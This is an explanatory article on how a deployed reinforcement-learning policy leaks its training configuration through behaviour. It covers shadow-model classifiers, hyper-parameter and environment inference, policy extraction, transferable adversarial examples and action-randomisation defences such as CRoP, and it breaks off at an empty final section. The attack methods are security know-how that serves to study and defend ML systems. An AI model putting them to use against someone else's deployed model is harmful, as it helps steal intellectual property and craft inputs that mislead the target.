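# Hiding how a deployed reinforcement-learning policy was trained: defences and their cost in performance

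## What a deployed policy reveals, and what there is to hide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work well. At each step, the program, or agent, receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and a new state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes game players, mobile robots and driving systems trained this way. After training, developers ship a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. They normally keep the training code and its settings to themselves.

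Anyone who can watch a deployed policy sees its actions, which carry traces of its training because agents trained in different ways tend to act differently in the same situation. A developer who wants to hide those traces has to change the behaviour or restrict who sees it. Because the behaviour is the product, hiding the traces can reduce performance. Research on how much secrecy a given loss of performance provides is still new and limited.

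### What goes into a policy

Performance here means the return, the sum of the rewards an agent collects, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly a reward loses weight the further away it is. A reward a hundred steps away counts for 37% of its face value when γ is 0.99 and almost nothing when γ is 0.9. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. An agent with the Q-values of the best possible policy only needs to take the action with the largest Q-value in each state to act well.

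The training configuration is everything the developer fixes before or during training: the algorithm, the network architecture, the reward function, the training environment and the hyper-parameters, which are settings chosen by the developer rather than learned by the program. Two common algorithms, deep Q-learning (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), show how long this list can get. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, in which a network estimates the Q-value of every action and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it acts at random to explore. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly and clips the training objective so that moving a probability far from its old value brings no further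 improvement in the objective. The PPO values below are the ones Schulman and colleagues used on simulated robots. The DQN values are the 2015 Atari settings as listed in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research.

| Setting | PPO, simulated robots | DQN, Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025 |
| Examples per update (batch size) | 64 | 32 |
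| Source of the examples | the latest 2,048 steps, reused 10 times | random draws from a memory of 1,000,000 steps |
| Network | two hidden layers of 64 units | convolutional layers that read the screen |
| Peculiar to the algorithm | clipping range, best at 0.2 | the copy of the network that supplies training targets, renewed every 10,000 steps |

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists reward clipping, a bonus for randomness and a learning-rate schedule among the further options a PPO developer has to set in the code. Mnih and colleagues also clipped rewards during training, changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This let them use the same learning rate for several games, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

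Both columns of the table give 0.99 for the discount factor, which is a textbook default. An attacker who guesses 0.99 without looking at the policy will probably be right quite often, so keeping the value secret isn't worth much. To show that a policy leaks a training setting, an attack has to beat the base rate, which is the accuracy of blind guessing.

Developers have two reasons to keep a policy's training configuration secret: a good configuration is intellectual property that can take many expensive trial runs to find, and knowing it helps with further attacks. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, give both reasons for the usual practice of offering only black-box access, where outsiders see the policy's actions in given states but not its code or weights. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing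 Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, found that a stolen copy made it easier to craft inputs that fool the original.

### Three things an attacker may want

Configuration inference means working out how a policy's training was configured from its observed behaviour. Du and colleagues infer the hyper-parameters this way, and Chen and colleagues infer the family of algorithm.

Policy extraction, also known as policy stealing or adversarial imitation, means training a copy of the policy from its observed behaviour. Chen and colleagues distinguish a copy that only earns as much return as the original from one that also reproduces the original's actions, including its mistakes. Neither kind of copy requires knowing why the original acts as it does. Rawat and Rust (2026) make the same point in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Imitation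 is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, and it does not assume that the actions were good.

Other attackers want the reward function or the training environment. Both belong to the configuration, but researchers use separate methods to recover them. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed agent maximises some reward and searches for that reward. Rawat and Rust point out that, unlike imitation, this gives predictions for situations outside the demonstrations. To show that a policy can also reveal its training environment, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained a DQN agent to cross a grid around some obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent kept taking the old detour, which showed where the obstacles had been. They then recovered on average 95.83% of the floor plan from navigation policies trained with policy gradient,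 although their attacker knew the reward function and the rules that a plausible floor plan obeys.

There isn't much reason to expect one defence to cover all three aims. Hiding the learning rate doesn't stop an imitator, who doesn't need it. A cap on queries may leave an imitator with too little data to copy a large policy, but a few telling decisions can still reveal a training setting. Hiding the algorithm, however, might also hinder copying, because Chen and colleagues' copies rarely reached high rewards when the attacker assumed the wrong algorithm.

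The most direct evidence of a mismatch concerns the reward. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 24 small grid maps, the largest ten squares by ten. They used eight methods that add noise during training to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that a small change in the protected data barely alters the probability of any output. They tested eight noise strengths, with a noiseless run for comparison, and then had an attacker who knew the map and the policy reconstruct the reward by inverse reinforcement learning. The reconstruction error did not depend on the strength of the guarantee. Extra noise therefore didn't hide the reward any better, although the guarantee sounds as if it should. This result doesn't show how accurate the reconstructions were.

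### What the attacker gets to see

The weakest attacker, which Chen and colleagues assume, can run the policy in its normal environment and record states and actions, but cannot tamper with the states or see confidence scores. Such an attacker depends on luck, because the situation that would tell two configurations apart may never come up.

An attacker who can choose the states a policy encounters doesn't have to wait for revealing ones to occur. Du and colleagues generate states designed to draw different responses from differently trained policies. This is easy in a simulator or through a programming interface, but with a delivery robot on a public street, someone has to physically place objects in its path.

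The strongest black-box attacker also sees the probability that the policy assigns to each action. Some interfaces report these probabilities, and an attacker can estimate them for a stochastic policy by querying it repeatedly in the same state.

### One choice that gives away a setting

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. One branch pays 1 at once, the other pays 2 nine steps later, and nothing else is at stake. The first branch is worth 1 and the second 2γ⁹. An agent that maximises its return therefore waits only if

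2γ⁹ > 1, that is, γ > (1/2)^(1/9) ≈ 0.926.

An onlooker who sees one choice learns whether the discount factor is above or below 0.926. The last column below is for a policy that randomises by the usual softmax rule, waiting with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2γ⁹)).

| γ | Worth of waiting | Choice of the return-maximising agent | Softmax probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | takes 1 now | 0.44 |
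| 0.95 | 1.26 | waits | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.83 | waits | 0.70 |

In this example, how precisely someone can infer γ depends on their access. An observer who sees a single choice cannot tell whether γ is 0.95 or 0.99. An attacker who sets up the states can lengthen the delay until the agent stops waiting. With γ at 0.99, the agent waits 68 steps for the doubled reward but not 69, which puts γ between about 0.9899 and 0.9900. An attacker who sees the softmax probability and knows the rule behind it can solve for γ from the original fork alone.

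*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the general version of the middle attack. It recovers an unknown discount function from the moments at which a decision maker switches from one action to another, because the two Q-values must be equal at those moments. The method requires a known reward, as does the fork. If the late reward is actually 2.5, an agent with γ at 0.91 also waits, and the onlooker's conclusion is wrong. If the developer clipped rewards in training, as Mnih and colleagues did, the late reward counted as 1, and the agent never waits, whatever its γ. One training setting can therefore mask the effect of another, which makes inference harder for an attacker who knows none of them.

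The discount factor γ can show in the behaviour of much larger systems. For language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason to a checkable answer, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that γ = 1 rewards only reaching the answer, while any γ below 1 favours the shortest path to it. The length of an answer may therefore reveal something about γ, though the paper is about saving computation, not leaks.

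A policy trained with γ = 0.99 waits at the fork, and waiting is worth 1.83. The developer could hide γ by making the agent take the 1 instead, which loses 0.83, or 45% of the value of waiting. Choosing at random with equal odds loses half as much on average, and reveals nothing about γ provided that policies trained with every other γ choose the same way. Both methods reduce the customer's reward, because the choice that reveals γ is also the one that earns more.

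Hiding how a policy was trained doesn't always reduce its performance. Where two actions have equal Q-values, the developer can choose between them by any rule without reducing performance. The developer can also safely remove a quirk in a state that never occurs in real use. One has to measure how much of the leak in a real policy can be removed in these ways.

### Where inference from behaviour has to stop

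An attacker cannot distinguish settings that produce the same policy, however long they watch its behaviour. For the discount factor γ, this means that whole ranges of values can't be told apart. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why for problems with finitely many states and actions. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or cross only finitely often. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore divides into finitely many segments, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes. Each segment has its own optimal policy, and in the last segment that policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1. At the fork there are two segments, which meet at γ = 0.926.

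The reward function, too, can be only partly recovered from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unchanged. The best known is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. An observer who knows a softmax policy's exact action probabilities can detect some changes that optimal actions alone would not reveal, such as a doubling of every reward. Even so, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the exact softmax policy cannot reveal potential shaping,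 or any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that preserves the action's average reward.

These results assume an agent that has reached the optimum, or an exact softmax version of it, but real training stops short of that. The definition of an optimal policy doesn't include the learning rate or batch size, yet attacks like that of Du and colleagues can recover hyper-parameters from behaviour, presumably because an imperfectly trained network retains traces of its training. So a developer shouldn't rely on the theoretical limits on what a policy reveals for protection.

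Information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on optimality. Let C be the configuration, as uncertain to the attacker, and B the behaviour. Their mutual information is

I(C; B) = H(C) − H(C | B),

where the entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, so that I(C; B) is the uncertainty about C that goes away once somebody sees B. Take the three values of γ in the table above as equally likely. The attacker starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, one choice by the return-maximising agent removes 0.92 of them, and the best guess is then right two times in three, against a base rate of one in three.

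Suppose the developer now passes B through some filter that rounds, delays or randomises it, and only the result Z gets out. If the filter works from B and its own dice alone, then

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; B).

By the data-processing inequality, processing the outputs cannot add information about the configuration. Skalse and colleagues prove a counterpart without probabilities, in which any ambiguity about the reward in one object carries over to everything computed from it. The attacker's analysis also processes the outputs, so no classifier can extract more than I(C; B).

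The inequality allows equality, so a filter can change the actions and still hide nothing. If it consistently swaps "left" and "right", for example, an attacker who works out the swap loses no information. The inequality also no longer applies if the filter itself depends on the configuration. If it adds more noise for one algorithm than for another, the noise level is a new clue. In a running system, B has to stand for the whole policy rather than one undefended run, because a changed action leads to a different state, where the attacker sees a response that the undefended run would not have shown.

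## Measuring how much behaviour reveals before choosing a defence

The mutual information I(C; B) limits what any attacker can learn about a configuration from behaviour, but nobody can calculate it for a real policy. The calculation needs the behaviour that every plausible configuration would produce, which takes at least one training run per configuration. An owner can instead get a lower bound on the leak by attacking the policy before choosing a defence.

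### The shadow-model audit

The standard attack uses shadow models, which are policies that the attacker trains with known settings to learn how those settings show in behaviour. An owner can run the same attack as an audit:

1. Choose a setting, such as the learning rate, and list the values that an attacker would consider.
2. Train several policies with each value, using a new random seed each time. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices during training.
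3. Record the actions of each policy, with only the access that outsiders will have.
4. Train a classifier that takes a record of behaviour and returns the most likely value of the setting.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on shadow models that played no part in its training, and compare the result with the base rate.
6. Apply the classifier to the deployed policy.

Each value of a setting needs several seeds, because policies trained with identical settings can still act differently. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of policies from scratch with the same algorithm and found that the two in a pair often favoured quite different actions in the same state. If policies trained with the same learning rate differ from each other as much as they differ from policies trained with a different one, their behaviour doesn't reveal the learning rate.

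The owner learns little from applying the classifier to the deployed policy. With five equally likely values, a blind guess is right one time in five, so a single correct answer could easily be luck. The accuracy on the held-out shadow models is better evidence because it averages over many policies. It can be expected to apply to the deployed policy too, provided that the owner trained that policy in the same way as the shadow models.

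The owner should also weight the test by how common each training choice is in practice. Training equal numbers of shadow models for five algorithms gives a base rate of 20%, but developers don't choose algorithms in equal numbers. If 60% of the products in a market used PPO, an attacker who always answered "PPO" would be right 60% of the time, and a classifier with 65% accuracy would add very little.

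Accuracy figures for different settings are hard to compare, because one setting may have two plausible values and another ten. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts them into bits. For M equally likely values and an error rate e,

I(C; B) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). A classifier that is right 90% of the time has extracted at least 0.53 bits if there were two possible values, and at least 2.54 bits if there were ten. The inequality only works in one direction. A classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the policy is safe, since a better classifier might succeed.

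### Telling five algorithms apart

Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2020. They wanted to copy policies, and they began by inferring the algorithm that had trained each one, which is configuration inference in its own right. They used five algorithms. One was DQN, and the other four (PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR) train one network to choose actions and another to rate them. The tasks were CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the Atari game Pong.

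For each algorithm and task, they kept 50 shadow models whose reward exceeded a threshold and recorded 50 action sequences from each, which gave 12,500 sequences per task. Their main classifier was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one action at a time and carries a memory forward. It received only the actions, without the states in which the policy took them. With sequences of 200 actions, it was right 82.4% of the time on CartPole, against a base rate of 20%. They also tried three other kinds of classifier:

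| Classifier, with its accuracy on CartPole policies from each algorithm | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 99% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 54% | 82.4% |
| Plain neural network | 79.4% | 47% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 41.8% | 60% |
| Support vector machine | 79.6% | 21% | 74.8% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| Random forest | 77.8% | 37.6% | 34.8% | 44.8% | 28.6% | 44.6% |

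By Fano's inequality, the recurrent network's average accuracy implies at least 1.30 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify which of the five algorithms was used. The figures for single algorithms are harder to interpret, because a classifier that always predicted "PPO" would score 100% on PPO and zero on the other four.

How much a policy's behaviour appears to reveal depends heavily on the classifier used to test it. The support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary between classes, recognised 21% of the DQN sequences, while the recurrent network recognised 95%. An owner who tested only with the support vector machine might have concluded that DQN policies are hard to distinguish from the others.

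Chen and colleagues think DQN is easy to recognise because it is the only one of the five algorithms that works purely by estimating the values of actions. The recurrent network identified every DQN sequence on Pong, and its overall accuracy was higher there than on CartPole. They think this is because Pong has six available actions and CartPole has two, so each Pong action carries more information. That's plausible, but the games differ in many other ways, and two tasks aren't enough to separate the explanations. Longer sequences also helped among the lengths they tried (50, 100 and 200 actions). Two hundred actions cover a whole CartPole episode but only 2% of the longest Pong games, so an observer of Pong could collect far more than the classifier received.

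### Why the 82.4% may be too high

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to the training set and the rest to the test set, without keeping each model's sequences together. On average, 40 of each model's 50 sequences went into training, so the classifier had trained on other sequences from practically every model in the test. It could score well by learning patterns specific to each model and matching them to its label, which would not help it classify someone else's policy.

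Medical statistics has the same problem when records from one patient appear in both sets. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for detecting such errors, measures the effect in simulations using the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC averaged 0.75 with a clean split, and putting the same subjects in both sets raised it by 0.089 on average. The increase was smaller with larger samples. These simulations didn't involve policies, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' figure, but the direction probably does.

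There is some evidence that most of the 82.4% accuracy does not depend on memorising the behaviour of particular policies. When Chen and colleagues tested the classifier on newly trained CartPole policies with altered networks or settings, its average accuracy stayed above 70%. An accuracy of 70% would still mean a leak of at least 0.84 bits.

All the shadow models used the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a library of reinforcement-learning code. Under those defaults, the DQN network had one hidden layer and the others had two, so the classifier could have been detecting the number of layers rather than the algorithm. An owner can avoid this by randomly varying settings other than the algorithm across the shadow models.

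Holding out whole models fixes the split. With 40 models per algorithm for training and 10 for testing, the test would use 50 independent policies, and an accuracy of 82% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the owner rotates the groups so that each of the 250 models is tested once, the margin falls to roughly 5 points. Recording more sequences from the same models doesn't help nearly as much, because if a model acts untypically for its algorithm, the classifier will probably mislabel all of its sequences.

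### Finding the telltale actions

An audit is more useful if it also shows which actions reveal the training algorithm. Chen and colleagues used LIME, which alters parts of an input and records how the classifier's output changes, to find the most influential action in each of 200 Pong sequences. For A2C, this was typically an "up" near the start of the sequence; for ACKTR, an early "down"; and for DQN, early idling. The influential actions for PPO (mostly "down") and ACER ("up" and idling) were scattered over the whole sequence.

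LIME's explanations could point to fixes that barely reduce performance. If a DQN policy's early idling doesn't affect the score, the owner can replace it with other actions without lowering the return. A clue that runs through the whole game, like PPO's, is harder to remove without changing moves that affect the score. But LIME explains only one classifier, and an attacker who trains a new one after the change may find a different clue. The owner therefore has to retrain the classifier on the defended policies before claiming any improvement.

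### Inferring the hyper-parameters

Du and colleagues moved from inferring the algorithm to inferring its hyper-parameters in *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (*IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, online 2025, 2026 volume). Their attack, HyperInfer, has to cope with the limited data a black-box policy gives the attacker. It also has to separate the effects of different hyper-parameters, which can be mixed together like those of reward clipping and the discount factor in the earlier fork example.

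To learn more from limited data, Du and colleagues designed two methods for generating revealing states. An inference framework then relates the policy's responses to the settings. They tested the attack on several kinds of policy in several environments and report accuracy above 90% in cases such as PPO on CartPole.

How much an attacker learns depends heavily on which states they test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attacker has trained ten shadow models with learning rate A and ten with learning rate B. In most CartPole states, the pole leans clearly to one side and all twenty models push the same way, so these states don't help distinguish A from B. The attacker searches for states where the models disagree and finds one where nine of the A models push left but only two of the B models do. If the target policy pushes left there, the odds are 9 to 2 in favour of A, which is a probability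 of 82%. If three such states gave independent evidence, the odds would rise to 91 to 1. In practice they will be lower, because one policy's responses in different states tend to be correlated.

The 90% figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many values the attacker had to choose between, and Du and colleagues' abstract gives neither that number nor the base rate. HyperInfer is the most direct evidence that hyper-parameters leak from behaviour, but its abstract doesn't help in choosing a defence, because it mentions potential defensive strategies without naming them or reporting any loss of return.

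### Recovering the training environment

A defender can test how much a policy reveals about its training environment without using a classifier. Pan and colleagues recovered floor plans by searching for a map that would explain the policy's behaviour. They generated 20 test plans of seven by seven squares and trained agents on them, giving the agents only the distances to the nearest obstacles in eight directions. The attacker starts with random maps that obey the known rules, such as walls one square thick and no sealed-off rooms. For each map, the attacker works out the best policy and counts the states in which it agrees with the target policy. The attacker then keeps the best maps, combines pairs of them and flips a few squares at random to produce the next generation. Pan and colleagues repeated the search from eight starting points and kept the highest-scoring map.

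Against agents trained with policy gradient, the attacker's search recovered an average of 95.83% of the map, which leaves about two of the 49 squares wrong. The attacker compared these agents' full action probabilities. DQN agents provided only their chosen actions, and the search recovered 89.55%, leaving about five squares wrong. On the map that Pan and colleagues examine in detail, the search against the DQN agent reached higher agreement scores than the search against the policy-gradient agent, yet it got more squares wrong. Evidently, many different maps lead to almost the same actions, and the probabilities help to tell them apart.

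Recovery rates in the nineties seem less impressive given that a much cruder attack recovered 61.31% of the squares for DQN and 68.55% for policy gradient. That attack generated random plausible maps and kept the one that agreed best with the policy. Because it used the policy to choose among the maps, its results aren't a true base rate. That would come from the best guess without any access to the policy, such as marking every square as free, and Pan and colleagues don't report one.

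Pan and colleagues also ran a shadow-model attack, with a cleaner test than that of Chen and colleagues' classifier. The attacker has a short list of candidate environments and wants to identify the one the developer used for training. For each candidate, Pan and colleagues trained policies with 32 seeds. They ran every policy in every candidate environment and recorded the mean and variance of the reward per episode. They then trained a support vector machine on the policies from 8 seeds and tested it on those from the other 24, so no test policy had contributed to the classifier's training.

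| Task | What differs between the candidates | Candidates | Base rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | torso density, joint friction or strength | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | torso density, joint friction or strength | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | speed of the hull | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| TORCS (car racing) | friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

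With 144 test policies, the Hopper figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gap above the base rate is far too large to be chance. However, the attacker needs to move the policy into five other bodies and read off the reward, which someone who only watches a robot at work usually can't do.

As a defence, Pan and colleagues suggest policies that have learned to cope with many environments, since these should reveal less about the one they came from. They didn't test this, and their racing results give some reason to doubt it. A policy trained on the normal road did equally well on rough and very rough roads, so it had generalised to some degree, and its best environment no longer identified its training environment. The classifier still reached 94.3% on this task because it used the pattern of rewards over all five surfaces, so partial generalisation evidently isn't enough. A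 policy that performed equally well everywhere would defeat this particular attack, but nobody knows how much training one would reduce the return.

A policy's inputs can also leak. *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models* (2023) describes an attack that uses recorded trajectories to infer which variables a policy observes and what values they take, and reports a high success rate.

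### Settings on a continuous scale

All of these attacks choose from a list. Many settings, such as the discount factor or the weight of a penalty in the reward, can take any value in a range, and an attacker can't train a shadow model for every value. Whether a few shadow models are enough depends on how smoothly behaviour changes between the values used to train them.

Amad and van der Schaar (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, although their purpose was to let users adjust a trained model without retraining it. They treat a hyperparameter, or training setting, as if it were time. In a given state, a policy's distribution of actions shifts as the setting increases. Their method learns this shift from the distributions at two or three values of the setting and estimates the rest. It uses optimal transport,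 the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. The method favours efficient paths that pass through regions where the observed actions are dense, so that it doesn't produce actions unlike any that a real policy takes.

They tested this on a simulated cancer treatment. The reward balances shrinking the tumour against preserving natural killer cells, which are part of the immune system, and a weight between 0 and 10 sets the balance. They trained PPO policies at weights of 0, 5 and 10 and took 1,000 state-action pairs from each, over a shared set of states. The method then imitated policies at eight weights for which it had no data. Its imitations averaged a reward of 102, compared with −38 for a neural network trained to predict the actions directly. The damage they did to the killer cells also closely matched that of real policies trained at those weights.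 In a second task, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the method interpolated between penalty weights of 1 and 5 and did only slightly better than the network, with an average reward of −6.09 against −6.71.

An attacker could run the same method backwards. Let p̂(a | s, λ) be the predicted distribution of actions in state s at setting λ, and π the target policy. The attacker looks for the λ that makes the two most alike over a set of states:

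λ̂ = the value of λ that minimises Σₛ D(π(· | s), p̂(· | s, λ)),

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. Amad and van der Schaar didn't try this, so how precise the estimate would be is an open question. Their results do make it plausible that three training runs could be enough for an attacker to estimate a reward weight anywhere in the range. An owner who audits only three widely spaced weights, and finds that the classifier can tell them apart, has probably not measured the whole leak.

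This may not hold for every hyper-parameter. A reward weight directly controls what the policy aims for, so behaviour can be expected to change gradually with it, but the learning rate has no such direct link to behaviour. The method also did well in the nearest test of a purely technical setting, which concerned dropout (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random), but that test used a small image-style generative model on two-dimensional data rather than a policy. Amad and van der Schaar suggest applying the method to the discount factor but didn't test this. They also warn that interpolation will be hard where behaviour changes chaotically with the setting. Their method handles only one continuous setting at a time, so an attacker who doesn't know the others still faces the tangled effects that Du and colleagues describe.

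### What the attacker gains from a correct answer

A leak is only worth closing if the information is worth something to an attacker. The best-known use is to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a policy choose a wrong action. An attacker who can't see inside the target creates them on another model and hopes that they transfer. Chen and colleagues tested this on Pong with the fast gradient sign method,

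s′ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ L(s, a)),

where s is the original state, L is the loss of the attacker's own model for action a, and ε was 0.15. Every input value moves by 0.15 in whichever direction increases the loss. They created 1,000 examples on each source model, used them on targets from all five algorithm families, and averaged three repetitions. The examples fooled the target more often when they came from a model of the target's own family. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that policies from one family have similar gradients, so an alteration that misleads one tends to mislead the other. PPO targets were harder to fool in general.

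This experiment probably overstates the value of knowing the algorithm. The source model with the matching algorithm was also a copy extracted from the target, while the models with other algorithms were ordinary shadow models that had never imitated it. The result doesn't show how much each of these two advantages contributed. Comparing the extracted copy with a shadow model of the same family trained from scratch would separate them.

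Some attackers don't need to know the target's hyper-parameters. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on image classifiers that try to determine whether a picture was in the training data. The shadow models used in such attacks ideally share the target's hyper-parameters. The paper's attacks use a grid of shadow models with many different settings, so an attacker can run them without knowing the target's. This is supervised learning, and the result may not hold for policies, but it suggests that hiding hyper-parameters is a weak protection against attackers who can train many models.

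### From a benchmark to a deployed system

CartPole has two actions, and its episodes in these experiments lasted 200 steps. A warehouse robot or a trading system has a much larger range of behaviour, so the 82.4% figure doesn't apply to it. It isn't clear whether a larger system reveals more or less about its training. More actions and longer records give an attacker more evidence, which fits the higher accuracy on Pong. But developers of large systems adjust far more settings, and each adjustment the attacker doesn't know about makes the effects of the others harder to identify. None of these experiments compares how well an attacker can infer the same setting in a small task and a large one.

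Auditing the actual system can take a lot of training time because the owner has to train many policies. One PPO policy in Amad and van der Schaar's cancer simulation took 3.5 hours to train. At that rate, the 250 shadow models that Chen and colleagues used for one task would take 875 hours, or about 36 days on one machine. Pan and colleagues trained their Hopper classifier on only 48 policies, which would take a week, plus the time needed for test policies. If a single training run takes a month, training even 48 policies is unrealistic. The owner then has to use a smaller version of the system or start the shadow models from a partly trained policy. Either shortcut changes the behaviour the audit is meant to measure.

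An owner's audit can also overstate or understate the danger of a real attack. It can overstate the danger because the owner has the exact training environment, the original code and a good idea of which settings are plausible, while an outsider may have to build a simulator from scratch. The outsider's classifier will also be wrong if the true algorithm isn't among its candidates, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their five algorithm families. The audit can understate the danger if the outsider has a better classifier, more revealing states or years of recorded behaviour.

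A reassuring result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that behaviour reveals little about training. Suppose the classifier gets 10 out of 50 held-out policies right, which matches the base rate of 20%. The margin of error is 11 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 31%, and a stronger classifier might do better. A positive result is more useful. If the owner can identify the learning rate of held-out policies with accuracy well above the base rate in a scaled-down version of the system, they have good reason to treat the learning rate as exposed in the full system until a test there shows otherwise.

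## Randomising the actions

If an audit finds a leak, the owner can alter the policy's actions without modifying the trained network. The simplest way is to take a uniformly random action with probability ε at each step, and the policy's own action otherwise. This makes the record of actions noisier, so an observer should need more data to copy the policy or infer its configuration.

Plain noise is applied equally often whether a wrong action would be harmless or disastrous. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps along the edge of a drop, and one of its four actions would take it over. With ε = 0.1, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step and reaches the end in only 8% of its attempts. In another part of its route, all four actions may be equally good, so the noise doesn't reduce performance there. It makes more sense to randomise where the choice of action matters little, which can be estimated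 from the policy's Q-values.

### A limit on the loss

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, proposed such a limit as a defence against policy extraction. They first showed how little data an extraction attack needs. Their attacker has a copy of the environment and records the states, actions and rewards of a CartPole policy. It copies the policy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which has two stages. A network first trains on the recording alone, with a loss that pushes the Q-value of each demonstrated action above those of the other actions by a margin. It then trains in the environment like an ordinary DQN agent, but keeps the demonstrations in its replay memory permanently.

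The attacker used the copy's Q-values to train a second agent, which chose when to tamper with the target's view of the state. Against a DQN policy in a game with 500-step episodes, an attack based on a copy made from 5,000 observations lowered the target's score by 491 points per episode and tampered with about seven states. With 1,000 observations, the attack lowered the score by 486 points but needed about eleven tampered states. Adversarial examples depended much more on the amount of data. Those made on the 5,000-observation copy also fooled the original DQN policy 175 times per episode, and those made on the 1,000-observation copy only about three times. Making an attacker collect more data would therefore hinder attacks that use adversarial examples far more than attacks that use a second agent.

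In Behzadan and Hsu's proposed defence, the agent compares the Q-values in each state and picks at random from the best action and every alternative whose loss is below a tolerance Ω. Their printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and would admit the alternatives that lose Ω or more, so anyone implementing the defence should follow the text. The text also specifies a limit on the total loss, but the pseudocode checks each step separately, and small losses add up over an episode. Behzadan and Hsu didn't test the defence or establish how many extra observations an imitator would need at a given tolerance.

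### How CRoP chooses an action

Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, turned the proposal into a method with two settings. One is δ, the probability of playing the policy's own action. The other is ρ, the largest loss that a substitute action may cause. In each state s, CRoP works as follows:

1. Take the policy's own action, π(s), and look up its Q-value.
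2. List every other action a for which Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) < ρ.
3. If the list is empty, play π(s).
4. Otherwise play π(s) with probability δ, and with probability 1 − δ draw an action from the list, each being equally likely.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 5.000, 4.995 and 4.200, with δ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.01. CRoP plays the first action 70% of the time and the second 30%, and never plays the third. If the second action had a Q-value of 4.9, CRoP would always play the first.

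This is the Q-difference version of the threshold. The two other versions look back one step and compare the action with V(sₜ₋₁), the value of the state the agent has just left. The advantage-inspired version admits an action if

Q(sₜ, a) − V(sₜ₋₁) > −ρ,

and the positive advantage-inspired version requires the difference to be at least zero. Piazza and Behzadan describe both as hindsight, in the sense that an agent that has just played badly should now play safe.

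A little algebra shows how the hindsight works. In an environment without chance, let r be the reward from the previous action and ℓ the value that this action gave up compared with the best one. Then V(sₜ₋₁) = r + γV(sₜ) + ℓ, and the advantage-inspired test admits actions that lose less than

ρ + (1 − γ)V(sₜ) − r − ℓ.

A diversion that loses a lot of reward makes ℓ large and lowers the limit on the next one, as intended. But the term (1 − γ)V(sₜ) raises the limit whenever the agent expects a lot of reward ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1, which Piazza and Behzadan assume, this term can be as large as 1, far more than a ρ of 0.01. So only the Q-difference version keeps the loss per step below ρ, and the bound below applies only to that version.

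### What the randomisation costs

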